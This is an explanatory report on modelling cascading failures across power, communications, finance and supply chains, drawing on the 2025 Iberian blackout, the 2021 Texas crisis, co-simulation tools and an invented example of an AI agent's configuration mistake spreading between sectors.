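News reports can make cascades look shorter than they are. A story about a blackout may mention the closed railway but not the factory that ran out of parts a week later. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) warns that some frequent knock-on failures are underreported even though they may matter a great deal. It adds that researchers have no standard way of collecting the data, and that past failures may be a poor guide to new kinds of disaster.

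Another weakness is that the published analyses stop in 2009, before most companies moved their computing to the cloud. Klaver and Luiijf point out in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* that newer digital services often belong to companies outside the traditional infrastructure sectors, sometimes in other countries, and many dependencies on them are hidden. Power networks, for instance, may rely on precise time signals from elsewhere. A reporter who sees a bank and an airline fail on the same morning may not know that both use the same cloud provider, and the database would then list two separate incidents.

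### Newer records cover attacks

Several datasets are larger or more recent, but they cover only cyber incidents. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) uses a University of Maryland database of 16,729 events from January 2014 to March 2026. The paper compares seven sectors, including utilities, finance and transport, by the share of events that disrupted operations. The database added automated monitoring of world news in 2025, so any later rise in the count could reflect better detection as well as more attacks.

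START, a research center at the same university, collected records of 524 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure from 1992 to 2021. Of the 474 it could classify, only about 24 (5%) were "cyber-physical", and the rest were "cyber-operational". For energy alone, pv magazine's *All 2022–2024 cyberattacks on energy infrastructure at a glance* (2026) describes a University of Belgrade dataset of 119 reported incidents over three years.

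These collections are much more useful for modeling the start of a cascade than its later steps, because they show which sectors attackers reach and what happens to the target. An entry for an attack on a phone company doesn't show which hospitals lost phone service, or for how long.

### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to nearly 60 million people, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). It is unusually well documented because European rules require an expert panel to investigate any event of this size. The table combines the panel's findings on the grid, restoration times from Power Peak Digest, and phone data that GSMA collected. The panel's findings come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

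| Time in Spain | Power grid | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing 2,010 MW disconnect in three steps. | Normal |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect, and the grid collapses. | Trains, traffic lights and card payments stop. |
| By about 14:30 | Most of the peninsula has no power. | More than 10% of mobile users in Portugal have no service. |
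| 15:30 | Spain has restarted eight separate "islands" of grid. | Passengers are still stuck on trains. |
| Evening | Power is returning area by area. | More than a third of mobile users in Portugal have no service. |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back. | Some services are still restarting. |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully back. | Long-distance trains resume later in the day. |

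High voltage drove the collapse. Generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. Many of the Spanish generators had also been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage but delivers no energy. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. The higher limit left only a narrow margin below the level at which generators disconnect. Operators could lower the voltage with devices called shunt reactors, but they had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The grid separated from France 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation, so operators had no time to connect the rest.

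Shortly before the blackout, operators had followed an agreed procedure to calm oscillations in the grid. It worked, but it also made things worse by reducing the flow on some lines, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

Automatic systems then cut demand, which is the standard response to a shortage of generation. The cuts could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and they probably raised the voltage further. A simulation that tracks only power flows and line limits would predict that the cuts helped.

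Sources give different sizes for the initial disturbance, even though the event has been closely studied. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, cited ENTSO-E's early figure of 2.2 gigawatts lost in 20 seconds. Power Peak Digest, describing ENTSO-E's interim report, gives more than 2.5 gigawatts, while the three losses in the final briefing add up to 2.0. The figures may cover slightly different periods and sets of generators. There is less doubt about whether the event was an attack. The Sun Malaysia reported that ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the findings pointed to one.

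The cascade between sectors was short and ran almost entirely in one direction. Trains, payments and phone masts were each one step from the grid, and the main longer chain ran through fuel deliveries to generators. This pattern is consistent with TNO's research. The cascade also shows that the number of steps is a poor measure of harm.

### The Texas crisis of February 2021

Texas is the standard example of two infrastructures that disable each other. Gas-fired power plants there need gas from wells and pipelines, and many of the wells, processing plants and compressors need electricity. In February 2021, a severe cold spell hit both at once. A joint inquiry by the US regulator FERC and NERC, published that November, and records from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, give the sequence:

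- Before February 15: Freezing weather cuts gas production and disables some power plants. Some plants already receive less gas than they need.
- February 15, 01:20: ERCOT orders the first cut in demand, of 1,000 MW.
- Shortly before 02:00: Grid frequency stays below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes, more generators could have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed.
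- That evening: The cuts reach 20,000 MW. Some of them hit gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical.
- February 17: Texas gas production falls to about 11.8 billion cubic feet a day, 45% below the previous week's average of 21.3 billion.
- February 17, 23:55: ERCOT ends the cuts after more than 70 hours.

The failure spread to water systems too, because treatment plants and pumps lost power and pipes froze. In a University of Houston survey, 69% of Texans said they had lost electricity, for an average of 42 hours, and 49% had lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. Texas health officials counted 246 deaths from the storm.

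Power cuts reduced the gas supply, which in turn caused more generators to fail, but this loop probably caused only a small part of the blackout. FERC and NERC attributed about 27% of generator failures in Texas and neighboring states to problems with gas supply, and about a fifth of the lost gas production to power cuts. Multiplying these shares gives a crude estimate that roughly 5% of generator failures resulted from power cuts that reduced the gas supply. The estimate counts failures rather than megawatts and assumes that gas lost to power cuts affected generators as much as any other lost gas. Even if the true share were three times as high, the cold itself would still have caused most of the damage.

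The Texas blackout was therefore mainly a common-cause failure, made worse by the interdependency between gas and power. A model that started with one failed power plant and spread the loss between the two sectors would give the wrong explanation for the blackout, even if it got the total outage right. Breaking the loop between the sectors was still worthwhile, because registering a gas compressor as critical costs far less than protecting thousands of wells from frost.

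### Using records to set a model's inputs

A modeler can estimate a propagation probability by counting past outages. If 60 of 200 recorded power failures also stopped a phone network, the estimate is 0.3. But if there were actually 2,000 power failures, and reporters ignored the 1,800 that had no effect on phones, the true figure is 0.03. An operator's complete log, even one that covers only one company, is therefore better for estimating this probability than a news archive.

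To estimate how long buffers last, a modeler needs different data, namely the time between the loss of a supply and the loss of the service that depends on it. Systems that never failed also count as evidence, because a phone mast that kept working through a three-hour blackout had a battery that lasted at least three hours. A modeler who includes only the masts that failed will underestimate how long the batteries last.

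Recovery records can show whether a model's recovery curve has the right shape. Many inoperability models assume an exponential recovery, which is fastest at the start. If Spain's grid had followed such a curve to 99% restoration after 15.5 hours, about 58% of service would have been back by 15:30. At that time the country was still joining eight electrical islands into one grid. Recovery from a total blackout starts slowly because power plants need electricity to start. Some of the first restart attempts in Spain and Portugal failed.

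### Backtests

To backtest a cross-sector model, a researcher would give it only the initial disturbance from a real outage and compare its predictions of which services fail, and when, with the record. The outage must be one the researcher did not use to set the model's inputs.

The Iberian phone data allow a small test of this kind. A model that gives every mast a four-hour battery predicts that no Portuguese mobile users lose service in the first two hours, but more than 10% did. It also predicts that everyone without grid power loses service after four hours. When the share without service passed one third that evening, the model's error could have been as large as 67 percentage points, depending on how many areas had power back. Giving masts a range of battery lives would reduce both errors.

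The main lines of research have not produced a published backtest of a full cross-sector model that states its error on an outage it was not fitted to. A few studies come close. Inoue and Todo matched their supply-chain model to Japan's industrial production after the 2011 earthquake, but they chose the settings after seeing the data. The New Jersey study of Hurricane Sandy compared its estimate of total loss with other estimates, which were also partly modeled. Hoff and colleagues used artificial networks to represent Phoenix, so their cascades do not correspond directly to cascades in the real city.

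Backtests should score each step of a cascade separately. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) sorts risk methods by how far they can follow an event's consequences, and argues that uncertainty grows with each step. If a model's probability for each of three links could be wrong by a factor of two, its estimate for the whole chain could be wrong by a factor of eight. The total might also be accurate only because two large errors cancel out, such as predicting phone failures too late and payment failures too early.

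### What carries over to AI-caused failures

Outage data on buffers, such as backup batteries, applies best to AI-caused failures. A phone mast's backup battery lasts just as long whether a storm or an AI agent cut the power, so the Iberian data on masts would apply in either case, unless the agent switched off the masts themselves.

Recovery times from past outages apply to AI-caused failures if the damage is similar and staff have their usual tools. Restarting a collapsed grid takes hours whatever the cause. But Spain's recovery time would be an underestimate if the control rooms relied on the AI system that failed, much as Rogers's engineers relied on the network they were trying to repair.

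A modeler can reasonably use records of past failures to study what follows from a six-hour loss of a phone network, but needs separate evidence for how often AI will cause such a loss. TNO's news reports from before 2009 contain no information about how often AI agents make harmful changes, and the records of cyberattacks mostly predate attacks that AI carries out without human help.

A modeler also cannot assume that AI-caused failures will start in one place, as most recorded cascades do. Klaver and Luiijf list shared software among the triggers of common-cause failures, but the definition they quote requires the failures to occur in "the same location or area". This requirement fits a flood but would exclude most of the CrowdStrike failure, which hit computers around the world.

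Simultaneous failures would also lengthen recovery. The Iberian blackout barely crossed the French border, and Spain could reconnect to a working European grid within hours. Texas utilities could bring in crews from other states. Suppose a region normally restores service in 12 hours with half its crews on loan from neighboring regions. If a fault in a shared AI model caused outages in those regions too, they would keep their crews at home, and the same repairs would take about 24 hours. Many batteries and fuel tanks that could last through a 12-hour outage would run out during a 24-hour one.

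## Tracing one AI failure through all four systems

To follow one AI failure through power, communications, finance and supply chains, a modeler has to join models that simulate different things on different timescales. For example, a power-flow simulation calculates the flow on every line, but the only input a bank model needs from it is which banks have electricity.

| Model | What it passes to the others | Typical time step |
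|---|---|---|
| Power | Which sites have electricity | Seconds to minutes |
| Communications | Which sites can exchange data, and with how much delay | Seconds or less |
| Finance | Which payments and loans go through | Minutes to a day |
| Supply chains | Which deliveries of fuel and parts arrive | A day |

### Joining the sector models

The simplest method is a chain, in which each model runs once and its output becomes the next model's input. A chain can't represent effects that feed back into an earlier model. For example, if the communications model runs after the power model and shows that repair crews have lost phone service, the simulated blackout still ends when the power model first calculated it would. Co-simulation can include this feedback because the models run side by side and exchange results as simulated time passes.

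HELICS, an open-source program from the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, coordinates runs of this kind. It lets each simulator advance to its next point in time only when no other simulator can still send it data with an earlier timestamp. Simulators can also exchange values repeatedly at the same simulated moment until the values settle. The user supplies the sector models, and HELICS can't correct errors in them, such as a wrong battery life.

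Exchanging results at fixed intervals can distort them. Suppose a power model and a communications model exchange results every hour on the hour. A power cut from 10:10 to 10:50 never reaches the communications model, while a 20-minute cut from 10:50 to 11:10 looks like a one-hour cut. Exchanging results every second would fix this, but a 30-day supply-chain simulation would then need 2.6 million exchanges. Having the power model send a message only when something changes is more efficient.

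Errors also multiply along the chain, but three errors of a factor of two combine to a factor of eight only if they all push the result in the same direction. If they are independent, a typical combined error is a factor of about 3.3 (2^√3). Joined models often share assumptions, such as how long batteries last, so their errors may not be independent.

### A rule model of power and communications

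Another option is to describe two systems with one set of rules. Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies*, did this for a power grid and its control network, using data from a utility in the US Southwest. In their modified implicative interdependency model (MIIM), every component is fully working (2), partly working (1) or failed (0). A rule sets each component's state from the states of the things it needs, using three operations:

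- Minimum: the component needs all its inputs, so the worst one sets its state.
- Maximum: any one input will do, so the best one sets its state.
- Mixed: if all the inputs have the same state, the component takes that state. Otherwise it is partly working.

A substation's gateway, which sends measurements to the control center, has a rule that in simplified form is

gateway = min(server, connection to the control center, max(grid supply, battery))

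If the grid supply fails but the battery works, the maximum is still 2 and the gateway keeps running. If the battery fails too, the gateway stops. The simulation applies all the rules repeatedly until no component changes state.

MIIM's predecessor had only two states, working and failed. In an example from *A Leader-Follower Game Theoretic Approach to Arrest Cascading Failure in Smart Grid* (2021), losing one communication component makes another fail completely in the older model but only reduces its operation in MIIM. MIIM's middle state is still coarse, since a hub that collects data from six substations is "partly working" whether it has lost one of them or five. Its update rounds also don't correspond to minutes, so the rules alone can't show when a four-hour battery runs out.

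Recent studies use MIIM to simulate how real outage patterns might affect a standard test grid with 118 nodes. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) runs MIIM on climate scenarios based on US outage data. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) turns almost 1.4 million county outage records from 2015 to 2023 into 21 regional scenarios. The number of counties in a region determines how many grid nodes the simulation disrupts first, up to ten. The severity of the region's outages determines whether those nodes start as failed or partly working.

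These conversion rules strongly affect the results. The Gulf Coast and Deep South scenario (176 counties) starts with seven failed nodes, while the Eastern Seaboard scenario (240 counties) starts with ten partly working ones. The Arizona scenario had the most persistent outages but little simulated effect, largely because its three counties become a single node. Central Texas scored 0.72 for severity, just above the 0.70 cutoff for complete failure, so a cutoff of 0.75 would have changed its starting state.

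In the high-impact scenarios, communication components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes. Ganbold and colleagues caution that the test grid does not represent the real US grid and that the results are not predictions for any utility.

### A machine-learning shortcut

The 118-node grid and its communication network have 446 components in MIIM, so there are about 1.6 billion ways for four of them to fail together, too many to simulate. In *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power—Communication Networks*, Roy and Hylviu (2026) ran 10,446 combinations of one to four failures through MIIM and trained a program to predict how severe each would be. The program uses 13 facts known before the cascade starts, such as how many links between power and communications the first failures cut. It is about 158 times as fast as MIIM.

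The program ranked failures in nearly the same order as MIIM, with a rank correlation of 0.849, where 1 is a perfect match. Roy and Hylviu also ranked components by the average severity of the failures that included them. For these rankings, the correlation was 0.838, close to the average of 0.854 between MIIM's own rankings from different samples of failures.

The shortcut is much worse at finding the most important components. Only three of its top ten were in MIIM's top ten, compared with five for a simple count of each component's connections with a bonus for gateways. One measuring device ranked fourth in MIIM but 247th in the shortcut, because it had no connections in the map the program used.

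Roy and Hylviu suggest screening with the shortcut and then checking the leading candidates in MIIM, but the second step can't recover a component that the first step discarded. An operator can reduce this risk by running all 446 single failures directly in MIIM, as Roy and Hylviu did, and using the shortcut only for combinations. A high rank also doesn't prove protecting a component would help, since the component may just have failed alongside more important ones.

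### An AI agent disables a fifth of communications

No published model covers all four systems in as much detail as MIIM covers two, but the inoperability equation, q = Aq + c, can give a first estimate. The numbers in this example are invented. Each coefficient is the share of output that the row's system loses if the column's system stops completely.

| System | Power | Communications | Finance | Supply chains |
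|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | – | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Communications | 0.6 | – | 0 | 0.05 |
| Finance | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 0 |
| Supply chains | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |

Suppose an AI agent with permission to change network settings makes a mistake that disables 20% of communications. The four equations are:

- power = 0.1 × communications + 0.05 × supply chains
- communications = 0.6 × power + 0.05 × supply chains + 0.2
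- finance = 0.3 × power + 0.7 × communications
- supply chains = 0.5 × power + 0.3 × communications + 0.3 × finance

In the first round, the 0.2 loss in communications causes losses of 0.02 in power, 0.14 in finance and 0.06 in supply chains. In the second, the loss in finance adds 0.042 to the loss in supply chains, and the loss in power adds 0.012 to the loss in communications. Later rounds add less and less.

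Now suppose the agent runs on an AI model that banks also use, and a fault in that model directly disables 20% of finance at the same time. This adds 0.2 to the finance equation.

| System | Inoperability, agent's mistake only | Inoperability, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Communications | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Finance | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Supply chains | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The shared fault more than doubles the loss in finance and raises the loss in supply chains by half, but it barely affects power or communications, because neither depends directly on finance in this example. The loss of 0.37 in finance applies if the fault and the communications outage stop different parts of the financial system. If they overlap by chance, the loss is about 0.33. If the banks with the faulty model include all those that lost their data links, it is about 0.20.

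### Four hours, with buffers

The static equation assumes that every loss arrives at once and lasts as long as the original failure. Suppose instead that the agent's mistake lasts four hours and the systems have these buffers, also invented:

- Substations run under local control for 8 hours without communications.
- Communication sites have batteries for 4 hours.
- Banks have generators for 24 hours.
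- Supply-chain firms can work for 2 hours on orders they have already received, and for 2 days without payments.
- Power and communications companies have a week's fuel and spare parts.

Payments still stop immediately without communications, and supply-chain firms stop immediately without power. The table converts each loss into minutes of the system's full output. For example, a 20% loss for four hours counts as 48 minutes.

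| System | 4 hours, static | 4 hours, with buffers | 12 hours, static | 12 hours, with buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 7 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Communications | 54 | 48 | 161 | 144 |
| Finance | 40 | 34 | 119 | 101 |
| Supply chains | 32 | 7 | 95 | 38 |

For the four-hour failure, the static estimate is 18% too high for finance, which has no buffer against losing communications, but for supply chains it is more than four times the buffered figure. The error is far larger if an analyst uses a daily model and enters the 20% loss for the whole day, which raises the supply chain estimate to 189 minutes, about 26 times the buffered figure.

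With buffers, tripling the length of an outage multiplies the supply-chain loss by more than five, because the firms use up their waiting orders and some lose power. The length of the initial outage therefore matters more than the static equation suggests. The AWS outage of 2025 lasted more than five times as long as its original fault, so an analyst who counted only the time needed to correct the agent's mistake could badly underestimate the loss.

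### Changing the least certain coefficient

The least certain number in the example is the coefficient for power's dependence on communications, because researchers disagree about what happens to a substation that loses its control signal. The coefficient is near 0 if the substation keeps working under local control and near 1 if it shuts down, as it does in some network models. The next table repeats the static calculation for the agent's mistake alone.

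| Power's need for communications | Power | Communications | Finance | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

At the top of the range, a mistake that disables a fifth of communications stops about two thirds of all activity across the four systems. The effect is this large because power and communications depend on each other, so a larger coefficient increases the loss each time it passes between them. By contrast, halving finance's dependence on communications, from 0.7 to 0.35, cuts the loss in finance from 0.17 to 0.09 and the loss in supply chains from 0.13 to 0.11, but hardly changes the losses in power and communications.

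For a four-hour failure, though, this coefficient makes no difference if substations really can run for eight hours without a signal. A modeler should therefore find out how long they can run before refining the coefficient.

### The Lloyd's blackout scenario and its successors

The best-known published scenario of this kind starts in the power system. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without electricity. In the most extreme variant, the attack damages 100 generators.

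The Cambridge team estimated the cost with a chain of models. A restoration curve shows what share of the region is still without power each day. The team combined this curve with estimates of the cost per unit of undelivered electricity to calculate the direct loss in each sector. Separately, it assumed that affected areas lose all their exports and half their consumption and labor productivity while the power is out. In the mildest variant, 29.5% of the US population loses power for an average of 3.78 days, which cuts national consumption by 0.61% over a quarter (0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78/91). The team then entered these cuts, along with a fall in confidence, into the forecasting firm Oxford Economics' model of the whole economy.

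| Variant | Average days without power | Direct loss to sectors | Loss of GDP over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.78 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 8.08 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Most extreme | 13.83 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Lloyd's estimates insurance claims at $21 billion to $71 billion. The scenario describes phone networks that work for several hours and then fail as batteries and fuel run out. But the direct loss is $16.1 billion per day without power in all three variants, so the totals don't reflect this delayed failure. That constant rate also conflicts with the report's statement that each extra day adds less direct loss. The wider economic loss does grow faster than the outage, rising from 4.0 to 4.6 times the direct loss.

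In the scenario, communication failures also slow the emergency response, but the published calculation starts from a fixed restoration curve and shows no feedback from communications to power. The four-system example would match this if power's need for communications were set to 0. Lloyd's says the scenario is improbable and not a prediction.

A later Lloyd's scenario starts with a cyber attack that hits several financial services organizations at once and could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. Lloyd's puts the annual odds of the scenario's three severity levels at about 1 in 30, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000.

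The closest successor that includes AI is GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which estimates that an AI-aided attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck to such an attack.

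The damage from GovAI's blackout works out to about $143 per person per day. The mildest Lloyd's variant works out to about $173 in direct losses, or $691 with the five-year loss of GDP. The two studies therefore have roughly similar estimates of the direct cost of a large blackout, and differ mainly in how much wider economic damage they include.

Insurers have also begun to write scenarios for AI failures, but they are not joined simulations. The Lloyd's Market Association's first set, published in January 2026, is based on a survey of 144 respondents, nearly all of them underwriters, according to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*. The association notes that the survey did not ask about losses AI might prevent. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports a scenario from AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, in which a severe AI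 event causes around $100 billion in direct losses.

An analyst simulating such an event would first need to know which firms would stop, and this is hard to find out. An outside scan can show that a company uses a particular AI model but can't easily show what for, according to Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by the insurance modeling company CyberCube. The scan therefore can't distinguish a bank that would stop without the model from one that uses it to draft emails.

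### Do cascade-aware scores change the priorities?

Many organizations rate the risk of each system separately. Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani (2026), in *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)*, tested whether adding dependencies changes the ratings. They studied LAMAD, an Omani company that makes AI-based metering systems for oil and gas, and divided its operations into 21 parts. Each part starts with a score out of 100 based on its own weaknesses and threats, then receives extra risk from each part it depends on:

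added risk = supplier's total risk × (1 − supplier's resilience) × (1 − receiver's resilience) × strength of the link × receiver's importance

For example, a supplier with a score of 80 adds about 4.5 points if both parts have a resilience of 0.7, the link's strength is 0.7 and the receiver's importance is 0.9.

The average score rose only from 64.2 to 65.8, and most parts gained less than one point. The company's virtual flow meter gained the most, 12.1 points, and moved from sixth place to first. The top seven parts changed order, but no new part joined them. The intelligent metering system moved from fifteenth to eleventh.

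Faraji and colleagues also report that strengthening the parts chosen by their method reduced risk by 78% more than strengthening those with the highest original scores. They tested this in a simulation and measured success by the method's own total score, which favors the method. The scores are uncertain because they rest partly on expert judgment and the paper's results are inconsistent. The metering system's total is 65.3 in the main results but 81.3 and 96.3 in two sensitivity tests that are supposed to use its actual settings.

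They found that resilience matters about twice as much as the other factors because they changed the factors by different amounts. They raised the metering system's resilience from 68% to 95%, which cuts the share of risk that gets through from 32% to 5%, a fall of 84%. They cut the system's importance and the strength of its links by only about half. In the formula, halving the share that gets through has the same effect on the added risk as halving either of the other two factors.

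The score also measures the risk a part receives, not the harm it could cause. LAMAD's AI engine has the highest importance rating of all 21 parts, and two other parts depend on it directly, yet its total score is the third lowest. To estimate the harm from an AI engine failure, an analyst would have to start the simulation there and add up the losses in everything that depends on the engine.
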